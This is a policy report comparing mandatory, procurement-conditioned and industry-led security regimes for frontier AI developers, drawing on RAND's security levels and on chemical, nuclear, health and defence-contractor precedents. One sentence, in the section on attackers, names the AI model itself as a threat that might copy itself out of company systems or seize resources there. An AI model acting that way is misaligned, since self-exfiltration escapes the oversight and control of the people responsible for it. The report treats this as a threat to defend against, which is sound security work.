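# Mandatory, procurement-conditioned and industry-led security regimes for frontier AI developers

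## What has to be protected, and the ways to require it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Criminals and hostile states have reasons to steal these models, tamper with them or use them to cause harm. A security regime is a set of rules, with some means of checking and enforcing them, for how firms guard against such attacks. Governments and industries have long run such regimes for nuclear plants, defence suppliers and payment cards. For AI, a government could impose security rules by law on every large developer, or only on developers that sell to it, or the industry could write and enforce its own. Without any of these, each firm handles its own security. The main study of these options, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025),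 reviews security regimes in other American industries for lessons that might apply to AI.

### What a developer guards, and against whom

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, supplied most of the vocabulary in this field. It gives two reasons for putting the weights ahead of everything else. First, they hold the results of expensive training, so a thief can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Second, the weights are practical to protect, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle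 out, and most people who use a model never need to read the file itself.

Algorithms, the design choices and training methods that make one firm's models better than another's, are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that they sit in source code, documents, chat messages, experiments and people's heads. A short conversation can give one away. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they never had exclusive control of it, and tampering is often a bigger worry than theft. The development environment consists of the machines, accounts and internal tools with which staff train and test models. An intruder there may be able to reach everything else, and may also find models that the firm never meant to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds of such models, including versions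 without safety guardrails that staff use for research, and makes these the first priority for tighter security.

This list covers three threats that call for different defences: theft, sabotage and misuse. A thief copies the model and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for a long time. Sabotage means damaging or secretly altering a model, its data or its data centre. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the temptation to sabotage grows as rival countries draw level, since even a subtle fault that gradually degrades performance could make the victim lose its place in the race. Misuse requires no break-in, because a customer with an ordinary account can ask the model for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers tend to handle misuse separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for instance, puts theft,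 sabotage and manipulation under "security" and dangerous use under "safeguards". Theft can also enable misuse, because someone with a stolen copy can remove the safety training and run the model without the developer's filters.

The attackers range from amateurs to intelligence services. Some already work for the firm, like the engineer Thiergart cites who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. She and the 2026 essay add a newer threat, the AI model itself, which might try to copy itself out of the company's systems or take control of resources there.

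### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by money, skill and reach. They listed 38 ways to get access to model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, and it includes the protections of all lower levels.

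| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers firing at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
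| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights outside production use on a fully isolated network, eight layers |

The last two rows differ in how much the attacker wants the target as much as in the attacker's skill. The leading cyber powers can each run an SL4-type operation more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 concerns the handful of targets they want most. RAND therefore words its SL5 claim more cautiously, saying that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it faces and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

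These levels are less precise than their numbering makes them seem. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND described the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a legislator who wrote "SL4" into a statute would be adopting a benchmark that experts dispute.

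In mid-2024 RAND also judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out detailed requirements in a first revision, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has described a purpose-built facility for running finished models at that level, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. Neither is evidence that any developer operates at SL5.

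Public knowledge of the security levels developers have reached rests mostly on outside estimates. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, said in May 2025 that these levels were not publicly stated anywhere. She guessed that most frontier firms were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. The 2026 essay describes them as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some SL4 measures. Its example is Anthropic, which in a February 2026 risk report described allowing only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure, and limiting the flow of data out of its network, though it did not enforce that limit in hardware, which SL4 requires. *After Mythos*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a more pessimistic assessment, that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. That is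 hard to reconcile with SL3, which should withstand crime syndicates.

Some of the incidents of 2026 support the more pessimistic reading. *Closing the AI Security Gap* collects reports that in April unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. In March a misconfigured publishing system had revealed the model's existence early, and the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was released by mistake. As the essay describes them, none of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they were lapses in fairly basic security, since RAND places supplier vetting and training against configuration errors at SL2. Anthropic appears to want a higher standard for the whole industry. The commentator Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's industry-wide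 recommendations name SL4.

### Whether firms will do enough unprompted

The case for intervention starts with the fact that a firm bears the cost of its security, while other people may bear much of the loss from a breach. In an invented example, a state copies a developer's newest model. The firm loses $1 billion in business, and everyone else loses $20 billion through attacks that the model made possible. A security programme costing $100 million would cut the chance of this theft from 10 per cent to 5. The programme is worth $50 million to the firm (5 per cent of $1 billion), so a manager who looks only at the firm's accounts will turn it down. It is worth just over $1 billion to the firm and everyone else combined. The public share of the loss could be large in reality too. Mitch and colleagues point to Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it could not rule out one of its models helping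 someone to develop biological weapons.

Competition further discourages developers from investing in security, which takes money and engineers and slows research. A developer that spends heavily while its rivals do not may fall behind, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Former employees of frontier firms have said that this fear of slowing down led to a lax attitude to safety and security.

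These two arguments support different remedies. If the race is the whole problem, firms would all spend more on security once they trusted each other to do the same, and an industry body with credible audits might create that trust. But such a body would do nothing about the public's share of the loss. Even firms that trusted each other completely would choose the level of security that served their own financial interests, which is a reason for someone outside the industry to set that level.

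Firms' current practices are also uneven. Mitch and colleagues found that the published security policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of standards. Frontier firms with such policies differ on which capabilities should trigger stronger protection and what that protection would be. Others have doubted that the danger is real. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of a threat to society from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

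The opposing argument is that developers already have strong reasons to protect their models. A frontier model is among the most valuable things its developer owns, and a thief could hand it to a competitor. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion the month before, so both have a great deal to lose and the means to protect it. They also employ people who understand these systems better than most regulators do. Several firms have made public commitments, though these are not legally binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how the company built its first policy, in 2023, on promises to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and weight theft if a model passed a certain level of capability.

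A second line of argument holds that the obstacle is technical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China could steal the most advanced American models today, but warns that developing even the ability to secure some weights against states could take years, because vast numbers of strangers use the models constantly. A law requiring that security would not create the hardware it needs, which does not yet exist. CSET recommends that the government offer intelligence and security expertise now and build on what companies already do, since comprehensive regulation may be years off.

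Complying with security rules costs money, and a requirement that a large firm absorbs easily can keep a small one out of the market. The rules can also slow large firms, while competitors abroad, in China for instance, may face no such rules. Even people who want the strictest security worry about this. Thiergart thinks that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that walling off information as intelligence agencies do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hamper daily work, and they could not agree whether the number of people with access to the weights should fall to a few dozen or fewer. Regulators would also have little experience to draw on. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is hardly any precedent for a security lapse at an AI firm that did great harm to the public, whereas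 the nuclear and electricity industries had known dangers to reason from.

The property argument works well for a thief who would set up as a competitor or demand a ransom. It is much weaker for a state that copies the weights quietly, because the developer still has its model and its customers. Outside estimates that firms are protected roughly against criminals and insiders, but not against states, are consistent with this account. They are equally consistent with the technical explanation that firms cannot yet reach SL4. If firms could reach SL4 and choose not to, compulsion has a clear purpose. If they cannot yet reach it, research money and government help may matter more than penalties.

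### Three regimes and self-regulation

A mandatory regime is based on a statute and binds every firm above some threshold. For AI, the threshold usually proposed is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A firm can avoid the regime only by staying below the threshold or outside the jurisdiction. Coverage, the share of relevant developers that a regime binds, is therefore high by design.

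A procurement-conditioned regime binds only firms that choose to sell to the government. The state sets terms as a customer that wants its own data and operations to be safe, and a supplier that dislikes those terms can decline the sale. How many decline depends on how much the business is worth to them.

In an industry-led regime, a body formed by the firms writes and enforces the rules. Membership is voluntary, but members agree to follow the rules, and the body can withdraw its certificate from any that break them. The threat of withdrawal has little effect unless customers, insurers or other members care about the certificate.

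Under self-regulation, each firm sets and checks its own rules, with or without voluntary help from government, and can change them when they become inconvenient.

These regimes overlap in practice. An industry body may draft rules that a government then approves and enforces, and other parties can add pressure. The policy researcher Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, would prefer a federal statute with fines, but he also lists insurers' criteria, investors' checks before large loans and conditions on importing restricted hardware. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity for developers that reach a given security level. All of these measures change the calculation in the example above, where the firm was $50 million short of a reason to act. A large enough expected fine or a profitable enough contract would close that gap.

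### What every regime needs

A security regime has four parts, whoever runs it, and Mitch and colleagues found that neglecting any one of them tends to leave gaps in the security that firms adopt. The first is an authority with the legal power to act and enough staff who understand the technology. The second is a set of security requirements. The third is compliance verification, which means checking that firms follow the rules. An inspector or a third-party assessor (an accredited outside firm) may visit, software may scan the firm's network, or the firm may have to report incidents. The cheapest check is self-attestation, the firm's own signed statement that it meets the rules, but this was not enough by itself in the regimes that Mitch and colleagues examined. The fourth part is enforcement, through fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or public naming of the offender. Overseers mostly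 hold these penalties in reserve and use the threat of them to get firms to fix faults.

Brundage's "standards, incentives, and evidence" is nearly the same list, but it leaves out the authority itself. The authority is easy to overlook because a law can create duties in a day, while hiring people who can judge whether a data centre would withstand a foreign intelligence service takes far longer. One advantage in AI is that there are few frontier developers, so an overseer could know each of them well.

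Requirements come in three types. Prescriptive requirements specify the measures a firm must take. For example, the payment card industry's data security standard requires shops and banks to map exactly where card data flows, control access to their networks and run specified tests. This approach suits an industry whose members all handle the same kind of data, and it makes compliance easy to check. Critics have long complained that firms complete the checklist without thinking any further about security.

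Outcome-based requirements set a goal and let the firm choose how to meet it. The federal standards for high-risk chemical facilities, which lapsed in 2023, set 18 such goals, including deterring theft and controlling access. Mitch and colleagues describe a university building that holds dangerous chemicals on an open campus. Requiring a perimeter fence there would make little sense, but good locks and entry checks on that building would meet the goal. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether each firm's plan is good enough.

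Risk-informed requirements vary with the danger each firm faces or poses. Under HIPAA, the US health records law, providers assess the risks to their patients' data and choose safeguards to match. Small practices have found this difficult because they lack the expertise.

RAND's levels mix the types of rule. SL3 is defined by an outcome, that crime syndicates and insiders probably fail, but its benchmark is a list of prescribed measures. Compliance with a pure outcome rule for AI would be hard to verify at the higher levels. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, so a clean record is weak evidence of security. An overseer would have to rely on substitutes such as staged attacks by skilled testers, or return to the list of measures. Risk-informed rules could determine which models need SL4.

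### Three criteria for comparing regimes

Mitch and colleagues compare the options by the security achieved, the likelihood of compliance and the burden on industry. The security achieved depends on how demanding the rules are and how many of the important developers they cover. It differs from compliance because a developer could pass every audit and still lose its weights to a state if the rules were too weak. American critical infrastructure has security rules, yet RAND, citing the US intelligence community's threat assessment, noted that several foreign agencies can still penetrate it.

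In a voluntary regime, the likelihood of compliance depends on whether a firm joins and whether it then does what it promised. Under a statute, the firm decides only whether to comply. The decision to comply depends on what the firm stands to gain or lose and on how likely a violation is to be discovered.

Burden is the money and staff time that firms spend complying with a regime, and the delay it causes them. It affects the other two, since a firm that finds a voluntary scheme's rules too burdensome can stay out, which leaves its models uncovered. A statute removes that option, so every firm above the threshold bears the burden, including those with the smallest security teams.

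## Security required by statute at chemical plants, nuclear sites and health providers

In the United States, federal law has imposed security rules on chemical plants, nuclear power stations and health providers, with very different results. A nuclear plant that breaks the rules can lose its operating licence. The health rules apply to more than a million organisations, but the government checks very few of them. The chemical rules had inspectors and a workable procedure, but they lapsed in July 2023, when Congress let the statute expire.

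### Chemical plants: from a list of substances to an approved plan

In 2006 Congress instructed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write security rules for high-risk chemical facilities. The resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), began the next year, and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) explains how it worked. It is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

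DHS listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", with a threshold quantity and concentration for each. Some, such as chlorine, could poison or burn people nearby if an attacker released them. Thieves could turn others into weapons with simple chemistry, and still others could do serious harm if a saboteur mixed them with a common substance such as water. The rules applied based on which chemicals a site held, whatever its industry, so they covered universities, paper mills and electronics makers as well as chemical manufacturers.

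A facility that acquired a threshold amount had 60 days to fill in an online survey. DHS used the answers and other information to score the facility on its vulnerability, the likely consequences of an attack and the terrorist threat. It released facilities it did not consider high-risk and sorted the rest into four tiers. By February 2020 about 3,300 facilities were in the programme. Proposals to regulate AI developers above a certain amount of training compute resemble the first step, because both use a quantity that the firm can measure itself. Under CFATS, officials then decided how dangerous each facility was, so crossing the threshold did not by itself bring the full set of duties. DHS depended on facilities to report what they held, which was the procedure's weak point.

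A high-risk facility then had 120 days to submit an assessment of its vulnerabilities and a site security plan. The plan had to meet whichever of the 18 performance standards applied. One required facilities to deter cyber sabotage, including unauthorised access to the systems that control chemical processes. The facility chose its own measures, and DHS decided whether they were good enough. Analysts read the plan and suggested changes, and DHS approved it only after inspectors had visited and compared it with the site. Inspectors generally returned within 12 to 18 months to check whether the facility was following the plan. A facility with a fault received a deadline for fixing it and faced a civil penalty for missing it.

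DHS was slow to judge thousands of individual plans. A congressman complained at a hearing that it had approved none of more than 4,000 by the end of 2011 (The Washington Times, 2012). Republican staff on a Senate committee later found that, seven years into the programme, DHS had still inspected almost none of the facilities it considered at higher risk (Associated Press, in Insurance Journal, 2014). The programme did improve, and in July 2019 it had 136 inspectors, or one for roughly every 24 facilities, a manageable load.

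### What the 2020 audit found

The programme's weakness was computer security. DHS issued guidance on meeting the standards in May 2009, saying it expected to update it regularly. Eleven years later, GAO found that nobody had revised the guidance or set up a process for doing so, although cloud computing had spread in the meantime. A DHS review in 2014 found no significant gaps but suggested considering rules on removable media, such as memory sticks, and on changes to system settings.

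Three of the five trade associations that GAO interviewed called the old guidance a useful baseline, but two said that their larger members had moved on to newer standards that matched or exceeded it. A frontier AI developer is much more like one of those larger members, so rules that became outdated in the same way would require little that it was not already doing.

DHS was also short of specialists, having filled two of its three posts for expert cyber analysts. They reviewed the cyber portion of security plans and advised on the hardest inspections. The shortage mattered little for most sites, because DHS rated 76 per cent of facilities as making minimal use of networked systems to control or protect their chemicals, and any inspector could handle those. But 4 per cent, or about 130 facilities, relied on such systems heavily enough to need an analyst's knowledge, as every AI developer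 would.

Even a good inspector had limited means of finding out whether the defences worked. GAO's auditors watched inspectors read policies and network maps, interview staff and tour server rooms. The programme did no penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break in, because it might disrupt a plant's operations. An inspector could ask staff to demonstrate a control, but a facility could supply documents instead if the demonstration would break its own policies. A pass therefore meant that the facility had the measures listed in its plan, not that those measures would stop a capable intruder.

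GAO made six recommendations, and DHS accepted them all. CISA carried out one by setting a schedule for reviewing the guidance. GAO closed the other five as no longer valid because the programme had ended by then.

### The lapse of 2023

Congress had to renew CFATS periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before its summer break, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). Paul argued that every company already has an incentive to protect hazardous chemicals. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards' expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports that he also objected that the rules favoured big businesses, which can afford compliance officers, and duplicated other agencies' work. He offered to let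 the bill through with an amendment against duplicate programmes. Observers expected a deal that autumn, but Congress did not reach one.

The industry wanted the rules back, partly because CFATS let companies have their staff and visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Paul's argument about incentives is at least plausible for fences and cameras, which a company can install by itself, but it does not apply to the watchlist, which private firms cannot search.

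When its authority lapsed, CISA could no longer demand reports, inspect sites or enforce plans. It had been vetting about 9,000 names a month, so after four months it estimated that facilities had made access decisions about some 36,000 people without a check. It said it would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist among them. That judgment rests on few cases, since vetting had identified only "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since it began. CISA also estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in those four months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*.

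It is harder to say how much protection disappeared. An article in HSToday credited CFATS with improving security at high-risk facilities by an average of nearly 60 per cent, through tens of thousands of new measures that no longer had to stay in place. That figure deserves some caution because GAO objected in 2018 that the programme's performance measure did not capture how much less vulnerable a facility became once inspectors had verified its planned measures, and DHS had not fixed this by April 2020. Facilities may also have kept most of the measures they had already paid for, but without inspections the government has no systematic way to find out.

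CISA lost its expertise more slowly than its legal powers. Roughly 100 inspectors at first moved to a voluntary advice programme called ChemLock, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Budget cuts then eliminated 178 posts and ChemLock itself, according to a budget summary quoted by the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) counts 52 CISA staff working on the chemical sector in fiscal year 2025, down from 214 a year earlier, and says that CISA has reduced or ended services including most on-site assessments. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA at least offer voluntary vetting, but DHS disagreed. If Congress revived the statute, the government would have to rebuild much of the workforce before the rules had any practical effect.

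### Nuclear plants: a defined attacker and a staged attack

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can modify, suspend or revoke the licence, which is a stronger threat than most fines because it puts the plant's whole income at risk. The NRC's security rules are meant to prevent "radiological sabotage", which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) defines as a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through radiation.

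Nuclear security rules start from a description of the attacker, called the design basis threat. The public version, in the federal regulation 10 CFR 73.1, includes well-trained, armed people who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattack. The NRC keeps some details secret, such as how many attackers a plant must be ready for. RAND's security levels for AI also start from the attacker, but nuclear sites have a legal duty to defend against the attacker described in their rules.

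In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to evaluate security at each nuclear plant at least once every three years, using mock attacks. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop it. These exercises come much closer to measuring security than CFATS inspections did. But the plant knows when an exercise is coming, so the result shows little about how the guards would do on an ordinary night.

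Between exercises, operators report security events and performance figures to the NRC, which conducts more inspections at plants with repeated or serious problems. Mitch and colleagues note that the NRC also publishes its enforcement actions. Operators have their own peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

### The enemy-state rule

The NRC does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to provide protection specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". This exemption is in *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, as reproduced by the regulations website CustomsMobile. The rule dates from 1967 and grew out of a dispute over a planned plant in Florida, where an objector wanted the reactors protected against attack from Cuba. A federal court upheld it the next year in *Siegel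 v. Atomic Energy Commission*, accepting that defence against foreign enemies was a job for the military and security agencies.

The NRC has repeated the exemption in later licensing rules, in *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* and again in *§ 53.110 Attacks and destructive acts*, which was in the federal code by May 2026. A plant must still defend against the design basis threat. Guards who can hold off a well-armed terrorist squad can also hold off an equally strong squad sent by a government, but the plant need not prepare for everything a government could send.

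This division of labour suits a reactor because the armed forces can do their part from outside the fence. They can shoot down an aircraft or threaten retaliation without touching the operator's equipment, and an attack on a power station would be hard to miss. Someone stealing model weights works through the developer's own accounts, suppliers and employees, which soldiers don't guard, and may leave no trace. If a statute for AI copied the enemy-state rule, developers would have to withstand criminals and insiders, roughly SL3, but would not have to defend against the attackers who worry security experts most. Nobody would defend against those attackers unless the government did so itself, inside the companies' networks or through intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks.

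A statute requiring SL4 or SL5 would oblige private firms to resist foreign intelligence services, a heavier duty than American law places on nuclear operators. That may be justified, since the developers control the systems that need protecting, but it strengthens their claim to public help with the cost and expertise.

The nuclear rules also offer a model for wording such a duty. A company often cannot tell during an intrusion whether the hacker works for a state, so a duty that depended on the attacker's identity would be nearly impossible to apply. A design basis threat avoids this problem by specifying the attacker's abilities. For AI, it might describe an intruder who can exploit previously unknown software flaws, has recruited one employee and has six months to work. Testers could then play that intruder, as mock attackers do at a reactor.

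### Health records: a mandate that few people check

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 protects patients' information, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. The penalties in the statute appear serious, including fines and, for wilful violations, prison. HHS also maintains a public list of breaches that affect more than 500 people, which the industry calls the "wall of shame".

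Compliance is difficult to check across the more than one million providers, insurers and related organisations that the law covers. In the early years HHS relied mainly on their self-assessments and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a reported breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Mitch and colleagues treat this as evidence that self-assessment is not enough. It is some of their best evidence, because the rules stayed in force and the audits revealed the failures.

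Between 2010 and 2023 the number of HHS investigators fell by 30 per cent, at one point to 60, while complaints and breaches rose substantially. With 60 investigators, each would be responsible for more than 16,000 organisations, and checking one a week would take over 300 years. In 2024 the department's inspector general concluded that HHS's audits were too narrow to show whether electronic records were well protected.

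Even a large fine does little to deter violations when audits are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a clinic would be fined $100,000 if an HHS audit found it without a proper safeguard, and that its chance of being audited is one in a thousand each year. The expected fine is $100 a year, less than almost any safeguard costs.

A HIPAA-style regime for frontier AI would not have HIPAA's problem of overseeing so many organizations, because there are so few developers, but it would still depend on breach reports and complaints. A hospital often learns that it has lost records because criminals demand a ransom or patients' data turns up for sale. A state that has copied a model has good reason to keep that secret, so a regulator that waited for reports might never open an investigation.

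### Official costs

In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter security rule under HIPAA that would make measures such as encryption and multifactor authentication compulsory with few exceptions. HHS estimated that compliance would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, or about $33 billion in total. The first-year cost averages less than $9,000 across more than a million organisations, but the burden is uneven because a small practice without security staff would have to hire help for work that a hospital group already does in-house.

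DHS analysed the expected cost of CFATS to facilities when it introduced the rules, and CISA published a retrospective analysis in 2020. Taxpayers paid separately for the inspectors and the vetting. The Associated Press described CFATS in 2014 as a $595 million programme, and the budget that eliminated the 178 posts listed a saving of $40 million. Neither figure includes what facilities spent on fences, guards and paperwork.

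Neither set of figures translates directly into a cost for AI developers. Frontier developers are few and rich, so the total for the industry could be far below $9 billion even if each firm spent many times what a clinic does. Delay might burden developers more than the expense. CFATS allowed a facility 120 days to submit its plan, and in the early years DHS then took far longer to approve it. A developer that had to wait for approval before training or releasing a model could lose its place in the market.

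### What passing a law achieves

A statute can almost immediately bind firms that would never have volunteered and give officials powers that no industry body has, such as searching a terrorist watchlist or shutting down a reactor. Chemical companies noticed when they lost access to watchlist checks.

Competent checking comes later, if at all, and depends on annual funding decisions. The NRC has some protection because it recovers most of its budget in fees from the firms it licenses. HIPAA's investigators and the chemical inspectors had no such protection. Steady funding would matter even more for an AI regulator, because it would compete for staff with the companies it regulates, which pay some of the highest salaries in the economy.

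Congress renewed CFATS in 2014 and extended it in 2019, but the programme's 2009 cyber guidance survived both votes unchanged. The expiry dates therefore did not produce the regular corrections that their supporters can argue a law about fast-moving technology needs. When a later renewal failed in 2023, the whole programme ended, including the parts that nearly everyone in Congress supported. An AI statute could instead put the deadline on the technical requirements, by ordering the regulator to revise them every year or two, and leave the regulator's authority in place until Congress votes to remove it.

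## Security as a condition of federal contracts for defence and cloud suppliers

The federal government also sets security rules for companies through its supply contracts. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) sets them for its suppliers, and a civilian programme called FedRAMP sets them for cloud services. For years the Defense Department relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. It began moving towards outside audits in 2025 but suspended the move in July 2026, before audits became a general requirement.

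### A clause that relied on suppliers' word

Much of the information defence suppliers handle is sensitive but not classified, such as the engineering drawings for a missile part. The government calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI). A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires any supplier that holds CUI to provide "adequate security". Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* explains that this generally means following NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard with 110 requirements. The supplier must also report cyber incidents, preserve copies of affected systems for investigators and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

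Suppliers had until the end of 2017 to meet the standard. By signing the contract, they in effect promised to do so, and the department seldom checked. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents, including stolen laptops, intrusions and data leaving their networks. The Secretary of Defense requested the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

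The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no CUI or kept the CUI on government systems. That left nine, plus a tenth company revisited from an earlier audit of missile defence contractors. The auditors found faults at all nine. Between them, the companies fell short on multifactor authentication, strong passwords, finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, encrypting removable media, physical security and limiting access to people who needed it. Most of these are basic measures that would stop ordinary criminals, but resisting a state takes much more.

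The auditors did not choose the nine companies at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of the industry was failing. The audit's findings about the department itself depend much less on the sample. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a supplier's security before or after awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved CUI, and did not reliably mark the documents that contained it. The department therefore could not have enforced the clause.

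The auditors recommended passwords of at least 15 characters and automatic locking of idle accounts, but the deputy to the department's chief information officer replied that federal rules on CUI prohibited the department from demanding more than the standard. The auditors disagreed, and the DoD Office of Inspector General still lists two of the audit's recommendations as open. According to Inside Defense, the office's later *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) found that universities and research firms, like manufacturers, were failing to protect CUI on their networks.

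### Outside assessors and the suspension of 2026

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it introduced in 2020 and simplified the next year. CMMC added few new security measures for most suppliers and was mainly meant to check that they had taken the measures they had already promised. It has three levels, which the department planned to bring into contracts in stages.

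| Level | What the supplier holds | Who checks | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | The supplier | November 2025 |
| 2 | CUI | The supplier at first, then an accredited assessor for many contracts | November 2025, then November 2026 |
| 3 | Certain especially sensitive CUI | The department's own assessment centre | 2027 |

The programme took five years to get this far. The department completed the rule creating it in October 2024 and published the rule adding it to contracts in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Self-assessments began on schedule in November 2025. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department suspended all later stages on 13 July 2026 and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme.

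The original clause still requires the same security from suppliers, but they no longer face a deadline for proving it to a third party. The department says it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", and it has told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirement from contracts that already include it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, notes that self-attestation failed the first time and that the department also asked industry how to make better use of it.

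The more than 1,100 responses totalled over 10,000 pages, according to DefenseScoop. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the respondents supported the pause. That is a small majority, given that the respondents were largely companies that would have to pay for the audits. In October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place on 18 November, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on it.

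By August about 2,000 suppliers had obtained a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, most before any general deadline applied. The figure comes from The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors, which also counts just over 110 assessment firms. On average, each firm had therefore certified about 18 suppliers in roughly a year and a half, or one a month. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who think the programme needs thousands of such firms. The Cyber AB disagrees and expects to have enough by the end of 2028. It blames part of the shortage on government background checks, which take several months for each assessor, although many of the suppliers' own staff handle CUI without one.

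The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping outside audits, so its claim that there is "absolutely no substitute" for them deserves some caution. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive. It had to meet the same standard, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice audit and government assessment that followed. The reason it gives would apply at almost any company. The people who fill in a self-assessment usually run the security themselves, so their managers may blame them for any fault they report.

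Outside assessors have a conflict of interest too, since the supplier chooses and pays them. Accreditation limits this but does not remove it. The audits also record the state of a network at one time, while the certificate lasts three years. A supplier that makes a significant change to its network in the meantime must pay for another full assessment, which discourages improvements, including those to security. The Cyber AB wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed, which matters a great deal for AI developers because their systems change far more often than a machine shop's. The Cyber AB also suggests adding penetration tests, which the chemical plant inspections left out too.

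### What a false attestation can cost

Self-attestation is backed by the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department has applied this law to suppliers that bill the government while knowing they do not meet their contracts' security terms.

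Since 2020, many defence suppliers have had to grade themselves against the NIST standard. They start with 110 points and subtract points for each missing measure, so scores can be negative. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, but a consultant it had hired later put the score at minus 142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its report until after receiving a subpoena. It settled for $4.6 million in 2025.

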